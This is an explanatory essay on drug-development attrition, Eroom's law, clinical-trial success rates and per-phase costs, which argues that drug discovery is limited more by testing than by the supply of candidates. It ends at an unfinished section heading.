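# Drug development attrition and Eroom's law as evidence of evaluation-bound search

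## How drugs are searched for, and what it means for testing to be the limit

Drug development means finding a substance that improves the course of a disease and showing, to a regulator's satisfaction, that the benefit is real and worth the risk. It is a search problem because chemists could make an effectively unlimited number of molecules, very few would help anyone, and nobody understands the body well enough to pick out those few in advance. Researchers therefore start with many candidates. A candidate is a molecule, or a molecule paired with a disease, that someone is considering as a treatment. Researchers discard most candidates using cheap laboratory tests and try the rest in people.

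Proposing drug candidates has become much easier since the mid-twentieth century, but output has not kept up. In the OECD essay *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell estimates that the number of new US-approved drugs per inflation-adjusted research dollar fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, a trend known as Eroom's law. One possible reason is that drug developers always had enough candidates but struggled to find out which ones work. Following one imaginary candidate from start to finish helps show what that would mean.

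### One candidate, from idea to verdict

Suppose a company wants a drug for chronic kidney disease, in which scar tissue slowly replaces working kidney until the patient needs dialysis. Its biologists first choose a target, which is the molecule, usually a protein, that the drug should act on. They pick an enzyme that is more active in scarred kidneys than in healthy ones, because it may drive the scarring, and blocking it might then slow the disease. But the enzyme may only be a by-product of the disease, in which case even a drug that blocked it perfectly would not help patients.

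Robots then test half a million stored compounds against the purified enzyme, and the chemists keep the few hundred that stick to it. They make variants of the best ones, test those, and repeat the process, with each round taking a few weeks. After about three years, one molecule, K-17, looks good enough to develop further.

To become a drug, K-17 has to stick to the enzyme, but it also has to dissolve, pass from the gut into the blood, reach the kidney in sufficient quantity, have little effect on other proteins and not poison the patient. Shaywitz (2026) reports in *AI in Drug R&D* that public databases list more than a million molecules known to act on some biological target, while marketed drugs number in the thousands.

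The company checks for these properties with proxy tests, which are cheaper tests that stand in for measuring the effect in patients. Examples are a binding assay (a measurement of how tightly a molecule sticks to its target), an experiment on cells, an animal model or a computer prediction. K-17 slows scarring in cultured kidney cells and in rats whose kidneys the researchers have damaged on purpose. Other animal studies show roughly what dose is safe. The rats' condition differs greatly from the patients', because the rats were injured two weeks ago and the human disease takes decades.

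Before anyone takes K-17, the company must send the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an application with the animal results, manufacturing details and the plan for the first trials. Reviewers have 30 days to block it and rarely do, according to *Step 3*, the FDA's guide to clinical research. The guide also describes the typical design of the three phases of human trials that follow.

| Phase | People | Usual length | What researchers want to learn |
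|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | Several months | What dose the body tolerates, and the acute side effects |
| II | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | First signs of benefit, and more about side effects |
| III | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug benefits patients, and its rarer or slower harms |

The volunteers in Phase I tolerate K-17 well. Most kidney patients will not need dialysis within a year, and the company does not want to wait longer than that for Phase II results. It instead measures the protein leaking into patients' urine, which tends to be worse in those whose kidneys later fail. The measurement researchers use to judge a trial is called an endpoint, and this one is a surrogate endpoint. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft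 guidance for drug companies, distinguishes surrogate endpoints from clinical ones. A clinical endpoint reflects "how a patient feels, functions, or survives". A surrogate endpoint does not measure any of that directly, but researchers expect it to predict a clinical benefit. They can often measure it sooner or more precisely, which allows a shorter or smaller trial. The FDA wants evidence for the link before it will rely on a surrogate. K-17 cuts urinary protein by a third, and the company goes ahead.

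In Phase III the doctors assign 3,000 patients at random to K-17 or a placebo and follow them for four years, counting how many reach kidney failure. They need the placebo group because kidney disease speeds up and slows down on its own, patients who expect to feel better often do, and doctors who know who got the drug may see improvement that isn't there. At the end, the two groups have reached kidney failure at the same rate, even though urinary protein fell again in the treated group.

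After ten years, the company knows that K-17 showed no benefit, but it doesn't know why. Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*, the companion to an essay by Daphne Koller, who runs the machine-learning drug company insitro, lists three reasons a drug may show no benefit. The target may have been wrong, too little of the drug may have reached it at a dose patients could tolerate, or the trial may have had too few patients, the wrong patients or the wrong dose. The K-17 result is compatible with all three, and each would call for a different next step.

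If K-17 had kept patients off dialysis, the company would have applied for approval, and FDA reviewers would have looked for substantial evidence that the drug works and then weighed its benefits against its harms. The agency long asked for two convincing trials, but it has been relaxing that practice for a while. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 onwards the most common number of studies behind a new approval was one. In February 2026 the FDA's leaders announced that one good trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the default. US law had allowed this since 1997, as the law firm Gibson Dunn points out in its briefing *One and Done*.

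Under the draft guidance on evidence, which followed in June, a company with a single trial needs either strong support from related trials or a result that is highly persuasive by itself. Where there was little prior reason to expect the drug to work, the usual statistical threshold may let through too many false positives. In *FDA Signals Greater Flexibility for Single-Trial Drug Approvals* (2026), King & Spalding, another law firm, reads the draft as offering no shortcut around the legal standard. A company still has to run a large trial and wait for it to finish.

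### Generator, proxies and the test that counts

This search consists of a generator, proxy tests and real-world evaluation. The generator is whatever proposes candidates, here the biologists with their enzyme and the chemists with their half a million compounds. Real-world evaluation is the measured effect of a candidate in patients, normally in a clinical trial. The cost per surviving candidate rises along the way, so developers run the cheap tests first and hope to bring only good molecules to the expensive one.

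The trial phases don't cleanly separate proxies from real-world evaluation. K-17's Phase II trial took place in patients, but the company scored it on urinary protein, so it worked as a proxy for Phase III. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) argues that, throughout the process, developers check nearly every decision only against the next stage. They learn whether the cell results agreed with the rat results, and later whether the rat results agreed with Phase II. If cell and rat results agree closely but neither predicts much about human kidneys, the early work will look successful without raising the share of good candidates. A proxy's usefulness depends on its predictive validity, which is the correlation across candidates between its scores and how well those candidates would do in patients. Developers never measure most of these correlations directly, because that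 would mean giving the rejected molecules to people too.

### Three ways for testing to bind

A search is evaluation-bound when the cost, speed or accuracy of testing candidates limits its results, so that adding more candidates alone helps little. Factoring a large number is the opposite case, because an answer is hard to find but easy to check by multiplying.

Testing can limit the search for drugs simply because there are too few final trials. A company with forty plausible kidney drugs and money for two Phase III trials will leave thirty-eight untried. Finding a forty-first drug would not increase the number it can test, but cheaper trials would.

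Testing in patients is also slow, and more money does little to speed it up. To learn from K-17 and design a better successor, the company first needs the patients' outcomes, and so would a competitor with ten times the budget. Running ten trials at once is no substitute for developing ten generations of drugs, each built on the results of the last. If it takes seven years to get from a finished molecule to patient outcomes, a career has room for five or six generations. The chemists working on K-17's binding to its enzyme completed dozens of rounds in three years, which helps explain why binding is what they improved.

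The remaining possibility is that the proxies pick the wrong candidates. The trials may then be affordable and well run but still fail one after another, because the company chose the molecules by testing them in rats with two-week-old injuries. Screening ten times as many compounds will find the company a molecule that does better in rats, but if results in rats hardly correlate with results in people, most of the extra screening is wasted.

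These limits trade off against one another. A handful of trials would be enough if the proxy were perfect, and researchers would have little need to test drugs in rats if trials were quick and nearly free. Trials were closer to that in the 1950s and 1960s than they are now, because doctors used many patients as what Scannell calls "experimental material". This may have been extremely productive, but it would horrify people today.

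### Why the case matters beyond medicine

Scannell and Bosley built their model around commercial drug research, but they think it applies wherever people use a series of measurements to filter a large universe of possibilities down to a few rare good ones. Drug development is unusual in having decades of records on what went in, what it cost and what came out, with the final results judged by what happened to patients rather than by the searchers' opinions. It therefore offers some of the best evidence on how far any generate-and-test process, including one run by AI, can optimize when generating candidates becomes cheap but testing them does not. Shaywitz reports Koller's point that AI systems improve rapidly where feedback is fast, accurate and cheap, as when a compiler checks code, and that drug development offers nearly the reverse. Researchers testing a kidney drug may have to wait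 to see whether patients' kidneys fail, and more computing power does not shorten that wait. The evidence is imperfect because patents, prices, regulators and investors also affect the record, and a search without them might behave differently.

### What the hypothesis predicts, and its rivals

If drug development is evaluation-bound, a large increase in the number of candidates should not by itself produce many more drugs, but better proxies or cheaper and faster trials should. Testing should also account for most of the cost and time.

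The claim about time is the easiest to check. Deep Phenotype divides up the 108 months from the choice of a final candidate to the drug's launch. About 54 go on treating and following patients, 26 on other trial work (opening sites, finding patients, cleaning data), 16 on regulatory review and 12 on the laboratory and animal work required before the first human dose. Trials therefore take 80 of the 108 months. The 54 is the newsletter's own estimate, based on standard phase lengths. More importantly, the 108 months exclude the years spent generating candidates, so the true share for trials must be lower. Scannell and Bosley note that failures account for most of the cost of a successful drug, which fits the hypothesis but would also fit several others.

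There are four main rivals:

- A rising bar: old drugs become cheap generics without becoming any less effective, so a new one has more to beat.
- Stricter regulation: regulators ask for more evidence than they used to, so each approval costs more.
- Exhausted opportunities: researchers have already used up the best targets and the more treatable diseases.
- Undisciplined spending: companies with money to burn paid for more people and projects than the science could use.

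These explanations overlap with the testing explanation and with each other. Stricter rules largely act by making trials bigger and slower, so anyone who blames regulation is already blaming a burden of testing. Scannell has argued for years that weak proxies hold the industry back, but he ranks the rising bar set by existing drugs as arguably the most important cause. He thinks it also worsens the proxy problem, because cheap generics push companies out of diseases with good laboratory models and into diseases without them.

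Some of the predictions are therefore stronger evidence than others. Exhausted opportunities would also keep output flat despite a flood of candidates, and strict regulation would also make trials long and expensive. Cases where someone improved the proxies or the trials but left the generator roughly unchanged are more telling. If output per dollar then rises a lot, exhausted opportunities would be a poor explanation, because better tests in a field with few good drugs left to find would mostly reveal failures sooner. Even then, a company that chooses its projects better has usually also cut its budget, so it can be unclear which change caused the rise.

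Five questions bring out how much any such episode can show:

1. What did the generator produce, and how much of it?
2. How did people score the candidates: by binding, in animals, on a surrogate endpoint, or by what happened to patients?
3. What did one score cost, in money and in time?
4. What came out at the end, in approved drugs or in patients who did better?
5. Which rival explanation fits the result just as well?

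K-17 does badly on the last of these. The company would have found a dud target if the good kidney targets had run out, but also if plenty remained and the rat results had led it to the wrong one.

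## Eroom's law: research spending per new drug since 1950

A single failure like K-17 fits almost any explanation, so sixty years of results from the whole industry should be more informative. The best-known analysis of those results is *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), by Jack Scannell, then an investment analyst, and three colleagues. They found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this pattern Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled backwards, because it is the reverse of Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years.

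### Building the ratio

For each year, Scannell and his colleagues divided the number of new drugs the FDA approved by what the drug industry spent on research, in billions of inflation-adjusted dollars. A drug counts as new if the FDA has never approved its active ingredient before, so new doses and new mixtures of old ingredients don't count. The count includes biologics, drugs such as antibodies that manufacturers grow in living cells. The spending figures come from an annual member survey by the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), a trade group.

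Using industry totals avoids the contentious task of calculating what any one drug cost. The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, an essay by a biotech investor, cites estimates from $161 million to $4.54 billion per approved drug, which vary because of disagreement over which costs to include. The industry total already includes the money companies lost on drugs like K-17.

If a quantity halves every T years, then over n years it falls by a factor of 2^(n/T). For sixty years of Eroom's law that gives

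2^(60/9) = 2^6.67 ≈ 102

which matches the hundredfold fall in Scannell's later essay for the OECD. The 2012 paper put the fall at around eightyfold. That works out at 6.3 halvings, or one every nine and a half years, so the two figures differ by little more than rounding. Either way, the ratio shrank by about 7% a year.

Scannell and his colleagues found much the same trend when they allowed for a five-year delay between research spending and drug approvals. Drugs approved in 2000 came mostly from money spent in the 1990s, when budgets were smaller, so dividing by the budget for 2000 makes the industry look worse than it was. But if approvals are flat and the ratio of approvals to spending halves every nine years, spending must be growing by 8% a year, and the budget of five years earlier is always smaller by the same factor of 1.47. Allowing for the delay therefore raises the ratio by 47%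 in every year without changing how fast it falls.

The decline was also fairly steady when measured separately over ten-year periods, which counts against any explanation that relies on a single event. A new law in 1962 might explain one decade of decline, but it would have to keep getting stricter to explain why the number of new drugs per dollar of research spending was still falling in the 2000s.

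The underlying data are imperfect. Scannell warns that such series can be "a Frankenstein's monster", stitched together from datasets that changed along the way. PhRMA's members are not the whole industry, and the early approval counts are uncertain. In 1974 the FDA's commissioner gave Congress figures showing 360 new drugs approved between 1951 and 1962, while the agency's later list has 227. The choice of count changes the early ratio by a factor of 1.6. That is a large discrepancy, but it amounts to only two-thirds of one halving. It would take several errors of that size, all in the same direction, to produce a hundredfold fall.

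### Flat output, rising spending

Eroom's law reflects rising research spending, not a collapse in the number of new drugs. According to Scannell, approvals fluctuated between 20 and 30 a year until about 2010.

Suppose, in round numbers, that the FDA approved 25 drugs in both 1950 and 2010, and that the industry spent $50 billion on research in 2010, or $2 billion per drug. If spending per drug was a hundred times lower in 1950, each drug cost $20 million in the same dollars, and the whole industry spent $500 million. Eroom's law refers to this pattern, in which research spending grew a hundredfold while the number of drugs approved each year stayed the same.

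Companies could afford to spend more on research per new drug because their profits also grew. Scannell estimates that the industry's net income in the early 1960s was about twice its research spending, and that financial returns on research only began to fall around 2000.

The ratio also treats all approvals as equal, although most new drugs offer patients a small gain and a few change medicine. The FDA's widely quoted annual list leaves out vaccines and gene therapies, including the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, because a different part of the agency approves them, as SCI's *The FDA approved these 46 new drugs in 2025* points out. The standard for approval has also changed. Before 1962, US law did not require companies to prove that a drug worked, so some of the drugs developed cheaply in the 1950s may have done little for anyone. The fall in *useful* drugs per dollar could therefore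 be smaller than a hundredfold. It could also be larger if the early drugs were unusually good, as antibiotics suggest at least some were.

Simple arithmetic does narrow down where the money could have gone:

spending per approved drug = spending per candidate tested in people ÷ share of those candidates approved

Lubroth, in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, quotes Scannell as saying that around 90% of projects fail in human trials. Even if every candidate had succeeded in 1950, a drop to one in ten would by itself make an approved drug only ten times as expensive. The rest of the increase, at least another factor of ten, has to come from spending more per candidate on trials, earlier laboratory work or company overhead. Rising failure rates probably contributed far less than a factor of ten, since Lubroth notes that trial success rates stayed roughly flat for fifty years.

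Misleading proxy tests can't easily explain why the industry spends so much more on each attempt, so they are unlikely to be the whole cause of Eroom's law. They do harm mainly by filling trials with bad candidates, which can explain why the success rate failed to improve when the laboratory tools did.

### The four causes

Scannell and his colleagues looked for causes that were big enough to matter and that got steadily worse. They proposed four, and Scannell told Lubroth that he still thinks they are broadly right for the years up to 2010.

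The **"better than the Beatles"** problem is the rising bar that old drugs set for new ones. Songwriters would struggle to make a living if listeners could get every Beatles record for free, never tired of them, and would only pay for something better. Drug companies face similar competition from old drugs. Scannell reports that generics, which often settle at around a tenth of the original price, rose from about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 to more than 90% now.

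Part of this problem is unrelated to testing, because a company may drop an effective drug if nobody would pay extra for it. But the rising bar also makes trials more expensive. The number of patients a trial needs grows with the inverse square of the difference it has to detect, so a drug with half the advantage over its comparator needs about four times as many patients. The rising bar can also make testing the limiting factor by pushing companies into diseases where the proxies are poor.

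One cause of Eroom's law, the **"cautious regulator"**, makes drug tests slower and more expensive. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, Congress required companies to show that their drugs were effective. Lubroth describes the rules since then as a ratchet, tightened by each scandal and rarely loosened. Scannell would now rename the "cautious regulator" because he thinks regulators mostly reflect what the public will tolerate.

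Merck's withdrawal of the painkiller Vioxx in September 2004 may have made the FDA more cautious. The FDA approved 450 new drugs from 1996 to 2010, according to a study by the consultancy Oliver Wyman reported in the trade magazine MM+M. Approvals averaged 36 a year up to 2004, which implies about 21 a year from 2005 to 2010. The timing fits this explanation, though companies may also have had fewer good drugs to submit. Eroom's law had already held for half a century by then, so the withdrawal cannot explain the overall trend.

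The **"throw money at it"** tendency developed because research had paid so well for so long that companies got used to answering problems with more people and bigger budgets. This has nothing to do with testing, but it matters a lot for interpreting the ratio, because money wasted on unnecessary projects raises spending per drug just as much as money the science required. High prices can have the same effect without anyone being careless. Scannell told Lubroth that in cancer, US drug prices have drawn in so much capital that many candidates are now aimed at a limited set of targets. He suspects that failure rates have gone up as a result, but says he hasn't seen a proper analysis.

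**The bias towards basic research and brute force.** Companies overestimated how much molecular biology and automated screening of huge compound collections would improve the odds that a molecule helps patients. Of the four causes, only this one directly makes testing the limiting factor. Scannell has reworked this part of the argument more than the others and would now stress predictive validity.

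The four causes came with no estimate of how much each contributed. Scannell himself complains that researchers have offered many explanations and not done enough to rank them. It's quite possible that testing accounts for most of the hundredfold rise in spending per drug, or that the rising bar for new drugs and loose budgets do.

### Are good ideas running out?

The list omits a popular explanation, that earlier researchers picked the low-hanging fruit and the remaining drugs are harder to discover. The Beatles problem sounds similar, but it could arise even if new drugs were as easy to discover as ever, because people who already have plenty of good drugs won't pay much for more.

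Scannell doubts that the easy discoveries have run out. Chemists could make a practically infinite number of compounds, and there seem to be plenty of targets that no drug yet exploits. He also argues that successful, cheap drugs would reduce the returns from new research on the same disease even if new ideas were as easy to find as before.

The best-known case for the other side is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues. They looked at a range of industries and found that research effort was rising and results per researcher were falling in nearly all of them. For drugs, they used PhRMA's spending figures from 1970 onwards. They divided spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, rather than correcting only for general inflation, to get a rough "effective number of researchers". In the working-paper version, research effort had risen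 ninefold by 2014. New drugs per unit of effort had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, then partly recovered, leaving an overall fall by a factor of 5.

If research productivity had halved every nine years from 1970 to 2007, it would have fallen by a factor of about 17 rather than 11. Skilled wages have tended to rise faster than prices, which probably explains some of the gap. The decline appears with both methods, but its size depends on how one measures research input.

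Bloom and colleagues were uneasy about counting drugs at all, so they also measured years of life saved. This is closer to what patients care about, but the choice of research input is again a problem. Between 1975 and 2006, the years of life saved from cancer fell by a factor of only 1.2 per research publication, but by a factor of 4.8 per clinical trial publication.

Clinical trials are hard to count. Bloom and colleagues relied on the US National Library of Medicine's labels for the types of papers in its database, but Durvasula, Eyuboglu and Ritzwoller (2024), in *Counting Clinical Trials*, show that these labels can be unreliable. The number of papers labeled "clinical trial" fell from 19,937 in 2005 to 7,518 in 2006, apparently because the library had moved to more specific labels. Durvasula and colleagues trained a language model to recognize genuine reports of drug trials in people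 and found about 150,000 from 2010 to 2022, with no upward trend.

Durvasula and colleagues conclude that the evidence for falling productivity since 2010 is too thin to rule out stable productivity. They also cite work finding that the cost of developing a drug was roughly constant from 2000 to 2018, which would date the end of the decline earlier than Scannell does. This usefully corrects claims about the recent past but does little to weaken the evidence for the long-term trend. Their census starts in 2010, Bloom's cancer figures stop in 2006, and neither Eroom's law nor Bloom's figures for new drugs rely on counting trials.

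Bloom and Scannell disagree partly because they use the word "idea" differently, and they can both be right. Bloom and colleagues measure ideas by results, so in their drug figures an idea is a new drug that reached approval. Saying that such ideas have become harder to find therefore restates the falling ratio and leaves its cause open. Scannell uses "idea" to mean an untested proposal for treating a disease. He thinks such proposals are easy to find and the problem is that few succeed when companies test them in people.

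An anecdote offers some support for Scannell here. The Century of Biology recounts a story from Ben Liu, who runs the drug developer Formation Bio, about pitching a promising drug to a large company. The company replied that it already had "more good drugs discovered than we can afford to prosecute". Liu has reason to like this story because his business depends on making trials more efficient, but the reply is the sort one would expect if trials were the scarce resource.

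Scannell's answer still has a gap, because only a handful of the thousands of untried targets may be able to help patients. If so, the opportunities are close to exhausted. The only reliable way to find out is to test the targets in people, which is the expensive part of drug development.

The computer chip industry poses a bigger problem for treating Eroom's law as evidence about testing. Bloom and colleagues report that keeping Moore's law going takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Yet engineers can switch on a new chip and measure it, while a trial can take four years to show whether a drug prevents kidney failure. By their figures, research productivity fell further in chips than in drugs, though the comparison is rough because they count a steady *percentage* improvement as constant output for chips and a steady *number* of new products for drugs.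 Still, research productivity can fall steeply where evaluation is quick and accurate, so a steep fall is not by itself evidence of slow or noisy tests.

### The turn around 2010

The decline stopped around 2010. *Breaking Eroom's law* (Ringel and colleagues, 2020), which Scannell co-wrote, documented the change. Scannell describes a modest rise in drugs per dollar and says the annual number of approvals has roughly doubled since. The recent counts for the FDA's drug center come from SCI up to 2025 and from *Every breakthrough in medicine in 2026... so far* (Hume, 2026).

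| Year | New drugs approved |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 50 |
| 2022 | 37 |
| 2023 | 55 |
| 2024 | 50 |
| 2025 | 46 |
| 2026, to mid-October | 46 |

At that pace, 2026 would end with about 58 approvals, close to the 2018 record of 59. The third quarter was especially busy; *FDA News Recap* (Brooks, 2026) lists 22 new therapies.

The FDA approved an average of just under 48 new drugs a year from 2021 to 2025. That is more than twice the roughly 21 a year in the lean years after Vioxx, but only about a third more than the 36 a year from 1996 to 2004. The earlier average is somewhat inflated by the 1990s, when the FDA was using new fees from companies to clear a backlog of applications. Even so, some of the improvement since 2010 is a recovery from an unusually bad period.

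The ratio also depends on spending, which has kept growing. Scannell told Lubroth that the number of drugs per billion dollars has "bumped around flat" since 2010. If approvals doubled while the ratio stayed about level, real research spending must have roughly doubled. Scannell's description of his own series seems a safer guide than The Century of Biology, which says he has shown the decline continuing steadily through the rise of AI drug discovery.

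If the number of new drugs per dollar had kept halving every nine years, it would have fallen to less than a third of its 2010 level after another fifteen years. Because it stayed flat instead, the industry gets about three times as many drugs per dollar as Eroom's law would have predicted, but still only about a hundredth as many as in 1950.

Scannell notes that the number of eligible patients per new drug has also fallen. Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, half for rare diseases*, reports that 25 of the 2025 approvals had orphan designation, a status that US law gives mainly to drugs for conditions affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans. A treatment for 5,000 people counts as much in the ratio as one for five million, so drugs per dollar could hold steady while patients helped per dollar kept falling.

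The recent drugs include important advances. By Hume's count, half of the 2026 approvals work in a new way. One of them, daraxonrasib, doubled median survival in people with pancreatic cancer who had already received one line of treatment. A simple count of drugs doesn't reflect this kind of improvement or the shrinking patient groups.

Scannell thinks better testing explains at least part of the turn. In his view, genetics has made it easier to find patients who share an underlying fault, particularly in rare diseases with a simple genetic cause, and to build laboratory models that predict how those patients will respond. But rare diseases also allow smaller trials and often bring higher prices, and either would attract companies even if the models were no better.

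### How much the ratio can prove

The series is strong evidence that a shortage of candidates was not the main reason new drugs were scarce. Scannell lists DNA sequencing, automated screening, X-ray crystallography and computational chemistry among the tools that arrived or became orders of magnitude cheaper between 1950 and 2010. If candidates had been the bottleneck, the number of approvals should have risen as these tools improved, but for sixty years it didn't. The decline may well have been worse without the tools, but then whatever counteracted them must have had an enormous effect.

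The ratio of new drugs to research spending is much less useful for identifying the cause of the decline. Calculations from failure rates show that spending per candidate rose at least tenfold, which fits both more expensive trials and bloated research departments. Rising standards for new drugs would produce the same steady decline as worsening proxies, and Scannell thinks both happened together. Eroom's law is therefore suggestive but fairly weak evidence that testing limits the search. It would be stronger evidence if the industry's rules, prices and choice of diseases had stayed the same while its tests changed, but all of them changed over the same sixty years.

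## Clinical trials: what one test in people costs and how often candidates fail

If companies now spend at least ten times as much on each candidate as they did in 1950, the cost of trials in people is the obvious explanation to check first.

### The odds at each phase

In the most recent large estimate, about one in fifteen programs that entered Phase I ended in approval. The estimate comes from *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), a white paper for Citeline, which sells databases of clinical trials. The paper covers 10,954 programs between 2014 and 2023. A program is one drug tested against one disease, so a drug tried in three diseases counts as three programs.

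A study by the biotech trade group BIO, based on the same database, is the usual older baseline. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) gives the BIO study's results for each phase.

| Stage | Pass rate, 2011–2020 | Pass rate, 2014–2023 | Lost here per 100 entrants, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 52.0% | 47.3% | 53 |
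| Phase II | 28.9% | 28.0% | 34 |
| Phase III | 57.8% | 55.0% | 6 |
| Regulatory review | 90.6% | 91.8% | under 1 |
| Likelihood of approval | 7.9% | 6.7% | |

Phase II has by far the lowest pass rate, but Phase I has recently begun to remove more candidates in total. More than 75% of programs passed Phase I in 2006–08, and fewer than 40% did in 2021–23. Chancellor attributes the drop to a change in how companies use Phase I, which used to be a safety check in healthy volunteers. Companies now often enroll patients and look for early signs of benefit, so they can drop weak candidates before paying for a larger trial.

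Pass rates in Phases II and III also fell, though by less. If companies had only moved their failures earlier, those rates should have risen, because the surviving candidates would be better. Perhaps early signs of benefit predict later results so poorly that companies relying on them drop good and bad candidates alike, which would fit the idea that weak proxies limit the search. The mix of programs has also changed. Cancer drugs have a 4.7% likelihood of approval, against 19.1% for drugs for blood disorders, and they make up a growing share of the total. Many follow closely behind a competitor's drug, and companies drop them when they no longer look different enough to sell. Chancellor also suggests that companies have taken on harder diseases, but doesn't estimate how much each change contributed.

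The decline in success rates may have ended. The IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a company that runs trials for drug makers, reported that success rates rebounded in 2023. Its *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics* described a further rise in the Phase III success rate in 2024. IQVIA (2026) reports steady rates across the industry and a higher Phase I success rate for AI-enabled programs at small companies.

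### Why published estimates run from 7% to 22%

Suppose a company tests one drug in five cancers and wins approval for one of them. Its success rate is 100% if you count drugs and 20% if you count pairs of drug and disease. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, estimated the likelihood of approval both ways from records of 21,143 compounds between 2000 and 2015. It was 13.8% across all pairs and 21.6% when they counted only each drug's lead disease.

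How researchers handle gaps in the records affects the estimated success rate just as much. Some drugs have a Phase I trial and a Phase III trial on record but no Phase II trial. Wong and colleagues assume that these drugs passed Phase II, either in a trial the database missed or because strong early results let the company skip it. The more common method leaves out these unrecorded passes and multiplies the observed pass rates. With the same data, it gave an overall success rate of 6.9%, compared with 13.8% using Wong and colleagues' method.

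Researchers also have to decide when to count an inactive program as ended, since a company may never start the next trial and not announce that it has stopped. Wong and colleagues count a program as ended if nothing follows within 360 days of Phase I, 540 days of Phase II or 900 days of Phase III. A shorter limit would count some slow programs as failures, while a longer one would leave some real failures among the programs "in progress", which the calculation excludes.

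The 13.8% for 2000–2015 and Chancellor's 6.7% for 2014–2023 were calculated by different methods, so they don't show that the success rate has halved. The more common method gives 6.9% for the earlier period. Successive estimates from Citeline's database, which fell from 10.4% to 9.6%, 7.9% and 6.7%, are better evidence of a decline because they share a source.

Schuhmacher and colleagues compared total drugs with total approvals instead of using phase-by-phase rates. They counted 2,092 active ingredients that 18 large companies had in trials between 2006 and 2022, and 274 first approvals by the FDA over the same years. The companies' approval rates averaged 14.3%. The pooled rate for all the drugs was 13.1%, lower because some of the companies with the most drugs did worse than average. AbbVie had the lowest rate, 8.1%, even though its arthritis drug Humira won approval for eight adult and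 four juvenile conditions and earned almost $200 billion. The method counts only a drug's first approval, so new uses for an old drug don't raise a company's approval rate.

*Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) collects 60 published estimates of the failure rate, going back to 1963. (NAMs are "new approach methodologies", or alternatives to animal tests.) The average failure rate was about 90% in the 1960s, 80% in the 1970s and 1980s, and 91% in the 2000s and 2010s. The early figures are shaky because they come from small surveys. One study estimated a failure rate of 90.5% for 1963–65 and another estimated 98.2% for US firms in 1963–66, so their success rates differ fivefold.

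Taken at face value, the fall in the success rate from about 20% in the 1980s to 9% in the 2010s would slightly more than double the cost of a new drug. That would equal a little over one of the more than six halvings in Eroom's law since 1950.

### Why candidates fail

Filipova and colleagues also gathered 36 datasets on the reasons for failure. On average, 77% of failures were biological, meaning the drug didn't help, it caused harm, or the body absorbed or broke it down in an unsuitable way. The rest were commercial or strategic decisions, or cases where the company gave no reason.

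The likely reasons for failure differ by phase. A traditional Phase I trial mainly uncovers side effects and dosing problems, because its healthy volunteers have no disease to improve. Phase II is usually the first test of whether the drug's mechanism matters in human disease. By then, laboratory tests have removed the molecules that don't bind or dissolve, animal tests have removed many toxic ones, and Phase I has removed those that people can't tolerate. None of these tests shows whether blocking K-17's enzyme would protect anyone's kidneys, so mistaken ideas about the disease tend to go undetected until Phase II. In Phase III, a drug can fail because its apparent benefit in a small trial was due to chance, because it is no better than existing treatment, or because a rarer harm appears among thousands of patients.

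Companies can stop developing a drug for commercial reasons at any point, so some drugs counted as failures might have worked. Chancellor names poor market potential as a leading reason for stopping, especially in cancer.

Filipova's team concludes that the biological failures show how badly animal tests predict human results. Several of its members belong to organizations that promote alternatives to animal testing. Groenen objected that poor decisions in clinical development and the economics of the industry could explain much of the attrition. The team replied in *Six decades of evidence* that the evidence doesn't establish this.

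The recorded reasons for failure can't settle the argument. A company that chose the wrong dose or the wrong patients would also report a lack of benefit. Nearly every candidate in a trial has passed its animal tests, so almost any biological failure is one that the animal tests missed, whether those tests are good or bad. To tell a good test from a bad one, researchers would also have to try the rejected molecules in people.

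### The price of one test

*Role of pharmacogenomics in drug discovery and development* reproduces costs by phase from a 2003 study by the economist Joseph DiMasi and colleagues. In 2000 dollars, they were $15.2 million for Phase I, $16.7 million for Phase II and $27.1 million for Phase III. The Phase III figure is low because these are averages over every candidate that entered Phase I, including the many that never reached Phase III.

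A sample of 1,316 drugs in Wong and colleagues' comparison of earlier studies allows a correction. Of these drugs, 71% passed Phase I and 45% of those passed Phase II, so about 32% reached Phase III. Dividing each phase's cost by the share of drugs that reached it gives roughly $24 million for a candidate that enters Phase II and $85 million for one that enters Phase III. Taking one drug through all three phases would then cost about $124 million.

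DiMasi's later study put the equivalent figure at $340 million, according to *Rethinking pharmaceutical development*. General inflation explains less than half of the increase, and the real cost about doubled. The two studies covered different drugs, so the comparison is rough, but a doubling would account for a large part of Eroom's law over those years.

The cost of a trial depends heavily on how many patients it enrolls and how long it follows them. *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (Teslo) uses the example of osteoporosis, which makes bones fragile, mostly in older women. Fractures are infrequent even in people at high risk, so a Phase III trial must follow 10,000 to 16,000 participants for three to five years to record enough of them. Such a trial costs $500 million to $1 billion, or roughly $50,000 to $60,000 per participant.

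Osteoporosis is especially informative because its main animal model is good. Rats whose ovaries have been removed lose bone much as women do after menopause, and their response to a drug predicts the human response well. Teslo reports that 83.7% of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with about 58% across all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development, and a poor animal model is unlikely to explain why there are so few. A search can be evaluation-bound because the final test is expensive, even when the proxy is accurate. The cost of trials may not be the only reason in this case, since cheap generic osteoporosis drugs may also have discouraged companies.

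### Twelve entrants for one drug

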